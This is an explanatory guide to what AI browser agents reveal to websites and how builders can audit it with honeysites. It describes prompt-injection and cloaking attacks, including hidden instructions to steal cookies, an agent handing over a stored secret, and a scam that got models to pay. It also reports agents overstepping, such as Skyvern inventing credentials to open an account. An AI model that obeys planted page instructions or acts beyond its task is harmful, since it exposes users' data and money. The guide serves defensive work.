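# What AI browser agents reveal about their infrastructure to the websites they visit, and how builders can limit it

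## What a browser agent is and what a website can see of it

A browser agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating a real web browser. If a user asks it to find a nearby sushi restaurant and book a table, it opens pages, reads them, follows links and fills in the reservation form. Each site it visits receives a connection from some machine, a set of request headers, whatever the site's scripts can read from the browser, and a stream of clicks and keystrokes. A site operator can often use this information to work out that the visitor is an agent, and sometimes to identify the product, control software and kind of host behind it.

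Builders of browser agents tend to reveal more to websites than they intend. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) notes that they often know language models better than they know browsers. A small choice of version, setting or add-on can change what a site learns.

### The parts and the loop

For an audit, it helps to divide the agent into five parts. The model decides what to do next. The browser, normally a copy of Chrome, Chromium or Firefox, loads and displays pages. The automation layer passes a description of the page to the model and turns the model's decisions into browser actions. It may be a browser extension, a library such as Playwright, or a program that uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the interface through which outside software inspects and controls a Chromium browser. The host machine runs the browser, and websites can see some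 of the machine's properties. The network exit is the point from which traffic reaches the public internet, which may be a home connection, a data centre, or a relay somewhere else.

Almost all developers of browser agents modify a standard browser or run their own software beside it rather than write a new one, because a modern browser has many millions of lines of code. The agent therefore looks mostly like an ordinary browser to a website, but each modification may create a difference that the site can notice.

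Ukani and colleagues describe the work as a loop. The software sends the model a description of the current page, and the model returns an action, such as typing into a box or going to a new address. The software executes the action, then either stops or repeats the loop with the updated page. Booking the table might take dozens of turns.

How the software describes a page to the model affects what the site sees later. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods. Some agents send the model screenshots. Others send the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, including parts hidden or off the screen. A third group sends the accessibility tree, a condensed list of buttons, links, headings and form fields with their labels. Many products mix these methods. An agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a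 button near the bottom of a page, while one that reads the DOM may choose the same button without scrolling, and a site can record the difference.

The model usually acts by calling a fixed set of tools. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes these tools as wrappers around a framework like Playwright or around CDP itself.

### Three places to run the browser

An agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser is the closest to ordinary browsing. One example is Claude in Chrome, which by late 2026 came with every paid Claude plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension reads pages, types, clicks and moves between sites using the user's existing logins. A site sees the user's real browser, with its cookies, on the user's own connection.

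Software on the user's machine can also start and drive a browser. Browser Use, a well-known open-source Python library, does this, and one setting determines which browser it uses. In the release of 22 November 2026, the setting "chromium" starts a fresh local browser with a temporary profile and deletes the profile afterwards (Zunic, 2026, *browser-use 1.0.8*). The setting "chrome" attaches to the Chrome the user has open, including its logins, which makes it similar to the extension case. With no setting, the library opens a browser on the company's servers. That default is fairly new. When Ukani and colleagues read the source code in 2025, the library looked for an installed copy of Chrome on the user's machine and fell back on a local Chromium. A builder who upgrades without choosing a browser may therefore move every visit to another machine and another network address.

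In the cloud arrangement, the provider runs the browser. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate remote computer. It keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions and cannot access those on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The same page warns that a site may block the cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser.

The IP address a website sees depends on where the browser runs. A browser on the user's device connects from the user's address even when a model in a distant data centre controls it, because only the browser contacts the site.

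A product's name may not show which arrangement is in use. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a local browser with its own state, and distinguishes it from a Chrome extension that uses the existing profile and from the cloud browser. "ChatGPT visited the site" could mean any of the three. Several measurements in later sections also concern products that have been withdrawn or were due to be. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now lists ChatGPT agent as no longer available, and OpenAI planned to retire the Atlas browser on 9 August 2026, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026). Those results are still good evidence about kinds of exposure, but they don't necessarily describe the successor products.

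### One visit, in order

When an agent opens a page on a shop's website, the server receives information about the agent in stages. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) orders its analysis by how soon a server can access each layer of that information.

The server sees the agent's **IP address** from the first packet, because it needs an address to reply to. It can look up the address's autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network the address belongs to, such as that of a cloud host, a university or a home internet provider. Reputation services also label addresses, for instance as belonging to a hosting company or having a history of abuse. A local agent uses the user's address and benefits from any good reputation it has. A cloud agent connects from a data centre or through a residential proxy, a relay that makes the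 traffic appear to come from a home connection.

To set up an encrypted connection, the browser starts a TLS handshake by sending an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional features it supports. The contents and their order depend on the software that wrote the message. Firefox and Chromium browsers, for example, use different encryption libraries. A TLS fingerprint such as JA4 condenses the message into a short code. Chrome shuffles part of its list on each connection, so JA4 sorts that part before computing the code to keep the code stable. Many applications can share one code, so a handshake that looks like Chrome's narrows the possibilities but doesn't prove which application sent it.

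**HTTP headers.** The browser then requests the page. If it uses HTTP/2, a common version of the web's request protocol, it first sends connection settings that vary between programs. The request's headers include the User-Agent string (which names a browser and operating system), the preferred languages, any cookies the site set earlier and, for a few agents, a signature identifying the operator. Any program can send any User-Agent, so the string is most useful to a site when compared with the other layers. For example, a site can tell that a request didn't come from Chrome if the User-Agent names Chrome but the handshake matches that of a simple download tool.

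So far the site has not run a line of code in the browser. It could already refuse the visit.

Once the page loads, its JavaScript can read the screen size, fonts, plugins, number of processor cores and the state of permissions such as notifications. It can also have the browser draw a hidden image and examine the result, which differs slightly with the graphics card and its drivers. These attributes reveal the host machine most clearly. An agent in a rented virtual machine reports that machine's screen and processor, not those of its user's computer.

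**Page changes.** The automation layer may leave marks in the page. *A Whole New World*, a 2025 paper on pages that only agents can see, notes that a site can test for an extension by probing for its ID or for resources it loads into the page. Visual aids are worth checking too. By default, Browser Use draws orange brackets for one second around whatever the agent clicks or types into, and keeps them out of the agent's screenshots. If a tool inserts such markings into the document, a page script could find them even though the model doesn't see them.

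**Clicks and keys.** A script can also record behaviour by listening for every click, scroll, pointer movement and keystroke and noting the time of each. Wang and colleagues computed how long each key stayed down and how much time passed before the next one. Kang and colleagues' script samples the pointer up to about sixty times a second and holds the events in memory, normally sending them only when the visitor leaves or hides the page. A builder watching network traffic during a task might therefore see nothing unusual while the script is recording.

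How early a site can respond to an agent depends on which signals are available first. Kang and colleagues found that network features were most useful at the start of a visit, and that behaviour added to them once there was enough of it to measure.

### Who is looking

Several organisations are often involved in serving a website. Many websites put their servers behind a content delivery network, a company that receives visitors' connections, serves stored copies of pages and filters traffic. The agent then performs its handshake with that company, which opens its own connection to the site's servers. Cloudflare, the best-known such company in these studies, served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. In their own experiment, Cloudflare stopped 61 visits, 40 of them by Browser Use, before the requests reached the researchers' servers. A site's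 owner may therefore never learn that an agent tried to visit.

Sites also include third-party scripts for advertising, statistics or security. Google's reCAPTCHA analyses cursor movements, cookies and browsing behaviour to assess whether a visitor is human, and Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser and device. When the browser fetches such a script, it connects to the supplier, who also receives the IP address, handshake and headers. A supplier whose script runs on thousands of sites can compare an agent's visits across all of them.

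### Recognising a visitor and recognising a type

Fingerprinting means collecting many small facts about a visitor and comparing the combination with those seen before. The facts need not be secret or unusual. Many people share a screen size or a language, but each added fact shrinks the group that matches on all of them. Unlike a cookie, a fingerprint is not stored on the visitor's device, so deleting cookies does not remove it.

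The technique is best known as a way to follow one person. Behaviour alone can reveal much of a user's identity. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and others, covering 150,000 users over two years, in which a user lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. To recognise an individual, a site needs a combination of traits that almost nobody else has.

Recognising a type of visitor instead requires attributes that all copies of a product share and other visitors lack. This form of fingerprinting matters most for agent builders. A website may be unable to tell apart a thousand sessions from the same cloud service, yet very easily identify them all as coming from that service. Human visitors use a wide variety of machines and settings, but *A Whole New World* observes that agents tend to look alike.

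Fayolle and colleagues measure this with a simple score. For a value of some attribute, such as a particular screen size, they calculate:

score = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

The first factor is high when the tool shows the value on nearly every visit, and the second is high when other tools rarely show it. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 and nothing else in the data did, so that value gets the maximum score of 1. The most common handshake from Claude's Chrome extension scored only 0.53, since ordinary Chrome and other local agents produced it too. These scores depend on the comparison group, which here was a dozen tools plus people browsing on two Linux laptops. A screen size that is unique in that group may be less distinctive on the open web.

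When an agent runs in the user's own browser, the cookies can identify the account holder, and the extension's traces or the style of clicking may also show that the account holder isn't operating the browser.

### Why older ways of spotting bots fall short

Automated visitors are as old as search engines, and most were simple. Tools such as cURL download a page's text without running its scripts, so they fail any test that needs a working browser. Chat assistants often do much the same when they only look something up. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their study because they typically sent plain requests like these. Frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright control a real browser, but traditionally they followed a fixed sequence of steps and got stuck when a page did something unexpected.

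A browser agent often uses the same frameworks, but with a model in place of the script. It can cope with a rearranged form or an unfamiliar pop-up, and it does ordinary tasks such as comparing flights or replying in a forum. Wang and colleagues add that many agents run in Chromium-based browsers with a generic User-Agent string, and that local agents connect from residential networks. Such a visit looks like a person's to a website that checks only the IP address and User-Agent.

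It also undermines the rule of admitting a short list of known crawlers and blocking anything else that behaves like a machine, which served site owners well enough for years. The owner of a railway site may welcome an agent that buys a ticket but want to block one that copies the whole timetable, and both may use the same version of Chrome.

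## Decide what is at stake: what a site can do once it recognises an agent

Recognising an agent does harm only through what the site does next, which might be anything from sending the agent to a lighter page to trying to steal its user's passwords. A builder who knows which responses would hurt their users can decide which exposures are worth removing.

### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking means serving different content to different kinds of visitor. Some site owners have long shown search engines one page and people another, and phishing sites show security scanners a harmless page to stay online longer. A site that targets agents can show an altered page only to them, while people and scanners see a harmless one.

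*A Whole New World*, which Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog published in August 2025, describes the attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the products on a website. The server checks the request for signs of automation, such as a data-centre address, a User-Agent that names an agent, or the browser property `navigator.webdriver`, which automation frameworks often set to "true". If the signs are weak, the server sends the ordinary page, and the attacker loses one target without revealing the attack. If the signs are strong, the server sends a page that looks the same but has an extra instruction in its code, for example to collect the user's cookies and browsing history and send them to another address.

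This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in content that the agent reads, in the hope that the model will follow it as if it came from the user. If the model follows the text and its tools can reach the cookies, the data leaves the machine. The text can also include an instruction to finish the original task, so the user receives a plausible summary and has no reason to suspect anything.

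Zychlinski tested a simpler version on an internal website. The site showed people a page of technical documentation, but showed a recognised agent a demand to authenticate itself with a secret stored in an environment variable, a setting on the user's machine where programmers often keep access keys. The page included the command for reading it. The attack worked on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

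Unlike many browser agents, Cursor can run commands on the user's machine. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or explain how the server recognised Cursor, and the cookie theft is only a scenario. The test is stronger evidence that agents will hand over a secret when a page contains a plausible request than it is that a site can reliably recognise a browser agent.

A second demonstration did involve browsing products. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that the company, which sells AI security, built test sites that showed one page to ordinary browsers and another, containing false information, to Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity. According to The Hacker News (2025), a trivial check of the User-Agent was enough to tell them apart. SPLX suggests that someone could use the method to sway hiring decisions or product recommendations.

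On live websites, researchers have mostly found a simpler method, which is to plant instructions in a page that every visitor receives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. It confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, about 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The paper describes cloaking-style defences against agents as recent and not yet widely adopted, but its method could easily miss pages that use them, because an archive holds the version of a page that its own crawler received.

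Khodayari and colleagues classed only 13 of these injections as attempts to extract data and 8,469 as attempts to make the model produce junk. Most models ignored them. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

Malicious cases seem to be increasing. Google scanned Common Crawl and found a 32% rise in them between November 2025 and February 2026, although most looked like experiments or pranks. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working review system.

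Cloaking against agents is therefore cheap and has worked in tests, but how often live sites do it is unknown.

### Attacks chosen for a model or framework

A site that can tell which model is driving an agent can tailor what it serves to that model. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found in *Known By Their Actions* that a site can often identify the model from what the agent does on the page. They argue that an attacker could exploit this in two ways, though they tested neither. The attacker could look up injections that already work on that model and show them only to agents running it, so an auditor using a different model would not see them. If the model is expensive, the attacker could also run up the user's bill with confusing menus and decoy problems that make it reason at length.

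Recognising an agent helps an attacker more when agents differ more in their weaknesses. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source agent set-ups, with seven models each, on 505 attack tasks that included harmful requests from users, injected instructions and deceptive page designs. They left out cases in which an agent also failed the same task without the attack, to avoid mistaking incompetence for caution.

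Injected instructions succeeded on average between 8.0% and 49.4% of the time depending on the framework, but only between 27.8% and 37.6% depending on the model, so knowing the framework would have helped an attacker more than knowing the model. The pairing also mattered, with GPT-4o resisting 83.8% of all attacks in the Agent-E framework and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0.

The same experiment shows the limits of disguising an agent. Even on some pages with no planted text, agents did unsafe things, such as filling in a credit-card field on a form for choosing courses, and a disguised agent would have made the same mistakes. On deceptive designs, the text-reading version of Browser Use failed 41.3% of the time without deceptive wording and 36.3% with it. Wu and colleagues suspect that obvious attack phrases sometimes make the model more cautious. In their follow-up tests, filtering what the model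 reads and tying each plan to the user's goal helped against attacks from web pages.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a real scam in which a fake documentation site for a Python library used hidden text to tell agents to buy a $3 developer licence. Zscaler, a security company, gave a test agent browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A site that could recognise those four could show the scam only to them and hide it from the other 22. Zscaler doesn't report that the scammers tried this, and human visitors saw the payment options too.

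A site can also try to waste an agent's resources without identifying the model. Google has already found a page that tried to lure AI readers to a second page, which streamed endless text.

### Blocking

Refusal is the best-measured response. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) measured it on the home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites in a standard ranking. The study used Playwright to visit each page in four browser configurations: Chromium and Firefox, each with a visible window ("headed") and without one ("headless"). All 40,000 visits came from a data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026. The study counted a site as blocking if it returned an error code meaning access denied, too many requests or service unavailable.

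More than 2,000 visits in each configuration failed for technical reasons, such as a domain that didn't resolve. The last column below excludes these and other unclear outcomes, so it better shows what happens when a site responds.

| Browser | Sites that blocked it | Share of all 10,000 | Share of visits ending in a normal page or a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 1,521 | 15.2% | 21.5% |
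| Chromium, headed | 721 | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Firefox, headless | 678 | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, headed | 677 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

Headless Chromium did worst largely because its request headers contained the word "HeadlessChrome". The researchers revisited the sites that had refused only this configuration, this time using headers that matched the headed version, and 75% of those that responded let the browser in. The other 25% must have relied on something else.

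Overall, 1,554 sites blocked at least one configuration. Gundelach and colleagues attribute 82% of these cases to bot detection, because either the response carried a known vendor's mark or the site treated the four browsers differently. The remaining sites refused every browser that reached them, perhaps because of the browsers' location or network.

Whether a site blocked agents depended far more on the company serving it than on its popularity. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% blocked at least one configuration, compared with 26.4% on Akamai's and 5.1% on Google's. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free plans, so the owner of a small site may be blocking agents without having decided to.

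Sites look for automation more often than they block it. Of the 7,944 sites whose scripts the researchers could observe, 46% checked for at least one property whose only use is to reveal an automated browser. Some of these sites may collect the result only for their statistics, so a site that lets an agent in may still have recognised it.

These rates are a rough guide for browser agents, because the study used plain Playwright with no language model. It covered one location over a few days and had no human visitors for comparison. Its setup most closely resembles a cloud agent loading its first page. A local agent on a home connection may be refused less often. The study loaded only home pages, so an agent that goes on to log in or pay may be refused more often than these rates suggest.

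### Worse content without a warning

A site can also let the agent in but serve it a worse page, with search results missing, an old price, or the useful part left out. Gundelach and colleagues counted such a page as a success because it arrives with the normal status code. They cite a 2021 study by Jueckstock and others, in which the crawler's configuration and the sites' defences changed the advertising and tracking domains it encountered by up to 19%. Because that result concerns advertising, it is weak evidence of how often sites give agents wrong facts or prices.

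This can be worse for the user than a refusal, because the agent passes on the poor answer as if it were complete. An agent could also easily report that a site is down when the site has blocked it. Of the 110 Akamai-served sites that blocked a browser, 103 returned an error with no sign of a bot-detection vendor. Builders can catch some of these cases by saving the status code and page from each visit and comparing a sample with what an ordinary browser receives.

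### Linking runs and customers

When many customers share one agent service, a site may be able to connect their visits. Even a site that recognises only the service may block every customer if some of the visits are abusive.

If cookies or a saved browser profile persist between runs, the site can link those runs. If the service reuses a profile for a different customer, the site can also link the two customers, and may show one of them the other's basket or account.

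A site can also link visits by tracking information that passes through the agent. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers placed unique strings on their own websites to work out which visits supplied content to which AI chatbot. Some of those visits had a generic User-Agent, so the header alone didn't reveal the connection. The study didn't try to link the customers of a browser agent, but the same idea could apply. If a site shows a made-up reference number in one session and the agent types it into a form in another, the two sessions share memory.

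### What site owners need recognition for

Most sites that look for agents aren't planning an attack. Gundelach and colleagues say that sites commonly use bot defences to stop scrapers and to stop criminals who try stolen passwords on one login page after another. An agent that fills in a login form quickly from a data-centre address can look much like one of those criminals.

Cost and licensing matter too, though the best figures concern crawlers that collect pages in bulk. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 on how many pages each company's crawler fetched for every visitor it sent back. Google's search crawler fetched about 14, OpenAI's 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. At the higher ratios, a publisher pays to serve pages and gets almost no readers in return. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and has also introduced a way to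 charge them per page. A site can bill or license only the visitors it recognises. A browser agent making one booking costs the site far less than a bulk crawler does and may bring it a sale.

Some site owners have started using prompt injection to protect themselves. Khodayari and colleagues found 4,093 injections meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to expose bots. A typical bot test asks any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. Employers put such tests in job applications to catch automated applicants. Because site owners and scammers use the same technique, a builder can't treat every planted instruction as an attack on the user.

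A site can fairly expect to know that a visitor is automated and who operates it, at least when the visit burdens the site or puts it at risk. With that information, the site can set limits, bill the operator or complain. Companies still dispute whether the law requires an agent to declare itself. A site has a much weaker claim to know the exact model, the framework's version or the details of the host machine, because those facts add little to billing and are useful to an attacker.

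Linking sessions is harder to judge. A ticket seller that allows four tickets per buyer has to connect each buyer's sessions to enforce that limit, but an advertising company that connects a user's sessions across hundreds of unrelated sites is building a profile that the user never agreed to.

This distinction also affects the choice of remedy. *A Whole New World* recommends that agents randomise their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors. This would make cloaking harder, but it would also hide agents from sites with good reasons to recognise them. The paper's other proposals avoid that conflict because they would help even when a site has identified the agent. One is to strip hidden text from a page before the model reads it. Another is to have a separate model with few privileges read the page and pass only structured data to the planning model.

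### Rating the exposures

The harm from an exposure depends mainly on what the agent can reach and whether the user would notice a problem in time. An agent that can only read public pages may bring back a false answer. One with a saved card can lose money, and one that can run commands can give away every key on the machine. The entries below are for an imaginary cloud agent that books travel with its customer's saved card, and builders would replace them with their own.

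| What is exposed | To whom | What it enables | How bad it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated browser on a cloud address | The site and its delivery network | Blocking, poorer content or an agent-only page | Moderate: failed or overpriced bookings |
| The framework, through marks it leaves in the page | Any script on the page | An injection known to work on that framework | Severe if the agent can pay without asking |
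| The model, through its pattern of actions | Any script on the page | A model-specific injection, or pages that inflate the bill | Moderate with a spending limit and payment approval |
| An outdated browser version | The site and its script suppliers | An attack through a known flaw | Severe if the browser can reach other customers' data |
| A profile reused between customers | The site and its script suppliers | Linking customers, or showing one the other's account | Severe: a privacy breach |
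| The operator's name, declared on purpose | The site | Limits, billing and complaints | Low: the site may fairly expect it |

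## Build a test site and measure what the agent reveals

Builders can find out which of these exposures apply to their own agent by sending it to a website they control. This test site, known in research papers as a honeysite or honey website, records what its visitors reveal. Builders run the agent there many times, have people do the same tasks on the same machines, and compare the records.

Reading the agent's source code can't replace testing it on a site. Wang and colleagues found that the delays between keystrokes in Browser Use's code didn't match those their site had recorded, probably because the browser had processed queued key events in bursts.

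### Set up the site

Any public website gets traffic from unrelated visitors, so an audit needs some way to separate the agent's visits from the rest. In *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, Li, Azad and colleagues put up 100 sites on domains that nobody had registered before and never advertised them. Each site still received an average of 1,235 requests a day.

The simplest way is to give every run its own URL. Wang and colleagues generated a random ten-character path for each visitor and returned a "not found" error to all other requests. Fayolle and colleagues added to the page a code that changed with every load, and the agent had to submit it in a form. This proved that the agent was using the live page and not a stored copy.

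A separate subdomain for each run is better still, because it also identifies the run in the connection log. The URL path is encrypted, but browsers normally send the host name unencrypted in the Client Hello. One wildcard certificate can cover all the subdomains. The agent should return to the same subdomain later in the run, since a browser's handshake changes slightly when it resumes an earlier encrypted session, as Fayolle and colleagues saw with Skyvern.

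The test server should handle encrypted connections itself, with no content delivery network in front of it. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, when the download tools cURL and wget visited a site behind Cloudflare, the logs recorded Cloudflare's address and handshake.

The test pages should require the same kinds of actions as the product's real work, because the site can't record how an agent scrolls if the agent never has to. The prompts should resemble what customers write, because wording can change how the agent acts. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an instruction to type rather than paste made Claude's Chrome extension use keystrokes, which it didn't otherwise do.

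Somebody should also watch the early runs. Skyvern sometimes went to the CAPTCHA supplier's website when a test site blocked it, and tried to open an account with invented credentials. Testers should give their agent only made-up personal details and, if the product allows it, restrict it to the test domain.

### Record four layers without adding traffic

The audit needs four logs:

- The connection log holds each visitor's IP address, port and Client Hello. Kang and colleagues kept enough of the Client Hello to recompute its fingerprint, because different software can share one code.
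- The header log holds the request headers in the order they arrived, along with the HTTP/2 settings.
- The script log holds the attributes that JavaScript can read from the browser. Wang and colleagues collected these with FingerprintJS, a widely used open-source library.
- The event log holds every click, keystroke, scroll and pointer movement, with its time in milliseconds.

An event logger can distort the other logs if it reports each click to the server as it happens. Every report is a new request from the agent's browser, with its own headers and perhaps its own connection. The auditor then can't easily separate the agent's requests from the logger's, and the counts and timing of requests are wrong. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues' script holds events in memory and sends a batch early only if 5,000 have built up. Each batch carries a session identifier and a sequence number so the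 server can put the batches in order. The researchers deleted these deliveries from the request log before analysing it.

Caching causes the opposite problem, because a browser that reuses a stored file sends no request. Fayolle and colleagues turned caching off for this reason.

Recording tools can also change the browser they observe. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compared crawls by agents with visits by people, found that browser configurations and instrumentation complicated its fingerprint comparisons. Putting the recording script in the page is safer because it leaves the agent's browser as customers will use it.

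### Join the logs

The four logs come from different programs, so the auditor has to work out which entries belong to the same visit. Fayolle and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They matched each visit to its browser attributes through the code on the page.
2. They matched the attributes to the server's request log through the IP address, User-Agent and session cookie, within a two-minute window.
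3. They matched the request log to the captured packets through the IP address and port number, within five minutes.

The port matters because several agents on one office network may share an IP address. Kang and colleagues also ran the ordinary crawlers in their comparison one session at a time, with a fixed gap between sessions, to avoid confusing one session with another.

Some visits will fail. Fayolle and colleagues started 1,449 visits and had 1,383 left after excluding 61 that Cloudflare stopped, three that timed out and two that had no matching packets. An auditor should record the failures, because the agent may have been most conspicuous in the visits that a defence stopped.

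### Repeat the runs and record people too

A language model may take a different route through the same page each time. In Kang and colleagues' study, seven of the 30 ChatGPT runs took about 700 seconds, far longer than the rest. An auditor who made only one or two runs could have missed this. Even a trace that appears in none of 30 runs could still occur in up to about one run in ten (at the usual 95% confidence level).

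The human baseline separates the agent's traces from the machine's. For a local agent, a person should do the same tasks in the same browser on the same computer. If the browser reports eight processor cores in both sessions, the agent isn't the cause of that value.

A cloud agent needs two baselines. One is an ordinary browser on a home connection, which shows how far the whole service stands out. The other is a person operating the cloud browser by hand, if the provider allows it. Any difference between that person's session and the agent's comes from the automation layer or the model, so moving to another host won't remove it.

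### Compare the agent with the baseline

One way to compare results is to use V, the score from Fayolle and colleagues described earlier. V is the share of a tool's visits that show a value (Intra) multiplied by the share of other tools' visits that don't (Inter). Adding up V over all the values the tool showed for an attribute gives A, the attribute's score.

In 20 visits by a person using Chrome, the main JA4 code appeared nine times, so its Intra is 0.45. Its V is 0.38, so its Inter must be about 0.38 / 0.45 = 0.84, which means roughly 16% of the other tools' visits produced the same code. Chrome's two other codes have V scores of about 0.36 and 0.08. The three V scores add up to an A of 0.82.

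Chrome's handshake wasn't distinctive, despite its score of 0.82 out of 1. Selenium, Playwright, Browser Use and Claude's extension all produced the same three codes on the same laptops. The score is high partly because the comparison group also includes Firefox, simple download tools and cloud agents, which mostly produce other codes. Fayolle and colleagues warn that a high A doesn't mean a site can identify the tool from that attribute alone.

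A also does not fall to zero when two tools are identical. If an agent produced Chrome's three codes in the same proportions as the person did, its A measured against that person alone would be 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.585. A builder who rewrote the handshake because of that score would be wasting effort.

A simpler comparison is more useful for an audit. The builder lists every value the agent showed, with the share of the agent's runs and of the person's baseline runs in which it appeared. Values that are common in the agent's runs and absent from the baseline are the first to investigate.

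### Three studies that ran this test

Three studies from 2026 followed this procedure on a larger scale, and then trained classifiers to name the visitor from the records.

| Study | Agents | Agent runs | Human baseline | What visitors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (FP-Agent) | ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude's extension, Comet, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern | 1,000 per agent | 56 students on their own machines, 546 sessions | Booked a flight, shopped for keyboards, replied in a forum |
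| Fayolle and colleagues | OpenClaw, Claude's extension, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern | 1,383 usable visits, including those by people and simpler tools | 40 visits from the two laptops that ran the local agents | Filled in a form on sites with different defences |
| Kang and colleagues (MARK) | AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents | 30 per agent | 30 people on one of the researchers' laptops | Worked through seven pages covering five situations |

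Wang and colleagues recorded browser attributes and behaviour, but didn't use the connection layer to classify visitors. They ran each local agent on every operating system that both it and their tools supported, to see which attributes came from the machine rather than the agent.

Fayolle and colleagues, mostly at the French research institute Inria, recorded addresses, handshakes, headers and browser attributes, but not behaviour. To test defences, they also built one open site and nine protected ones. The protections included a robots.txt file (which asks crawlers to stay away), CAPTCHAs, a computing puzzle and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, got through all nine using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and so did Claude's extension. The researchers could still identify both agents from the data they had recorded. Both agents also benefited from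 running on a university network. Cloudflare's bot-blocking mode let through even cURL, a basic command-line tool, which the researchers attributed to the good reputation of the university's addresses. Builders should therefore test from the network their customers will use.

Kang and colleagues designed their pages to expose differences in how agents read and act. Three pages had an input box and a button, and one of those buttons did nothing. The others had a panel to scroll, a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over its panel, a quiz whose hidden labels contradicted the visible answers, and a confirmation that arrived 1.5 to 3 seconds after the click. The three open-source agents all used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between them came from the software around the model.

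### What combining the layers adds

Fayolle and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest, repeating the process ten times. They left out the simple download tools, which don't run scripts.

| Information available | Share of visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS handshake | 0.454 |
| IP address and network | 0.596 |
| IP address and handshake | 0.806 |
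| Browser attributes and headers | 0.931 |
| All of these | 0.993 |

The IP address and the handshake work better together because each fails on different visitors. But the combination mainly distinguishes cloud agents, and the site also needs to read browser attributes to tell local agents apart.

Kang and colleagues' classifier identified every complete visit correctly, even from behaviour alone. It did less well early in a visit, when it had to rely mostly on network features. After three requests, the combined classifier had an F1 score of just over 60%. (F1 runs from 0 to 100% and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.) That is much better than guessing among about ten kinds of visitor, but a site that acted at that point would often be wrong.

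Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Browser attributes alone gave an F1 of 0.82, and adding behaviour raised it to 1.00. The combined score levelled off after about a minute of activity, compared with about three minutes for behaviour alone.

Builders can't assume that fixing one layer makes the agent anonymous, because a site may get the same information from another layer.

### Why near-perfect scores don't carry over to the open web

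Scores like these are common in security research, but they are often lower outside the laboratory. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each. Several of these pitfalls apply here.

All three studies use closed-set tests, in which every visit comes from a kind of visitor the classifier has already seen. The classifier only has to pick the best match from six or seven agents. It never has to return "none of these", which would often be the right answer on the open web.

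Lugoloobi and colleagues tried the harder, open-set version with the models behind agents. They trained a classifier on 13 models and tested whether it could detect that visits by a fourteenth came from a model outside its training data, repeating this for each model in turn. On their measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, which had the highest identification score when the classifier was trained on it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets. A new agent may go unidentified at first, but probably not for long, since a site that collects labelled visits from it can retrain such a classifier in seconds.

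A classifier can also learn the wrong thing. In an example from Arp and colleagues, many of the attacks in a detector's training data come from one part of the network, so the detector learns to recognise that address range instead of the attacks. Here, a classifier could learn to recognise the researchers' equipment. In Kang and colleagues' study, everyone in the human group used the same laptop. The students in Wang and colleagues' study used their own machines, and none of their browser fingerprints matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn that such matches could well occur elsewhere.

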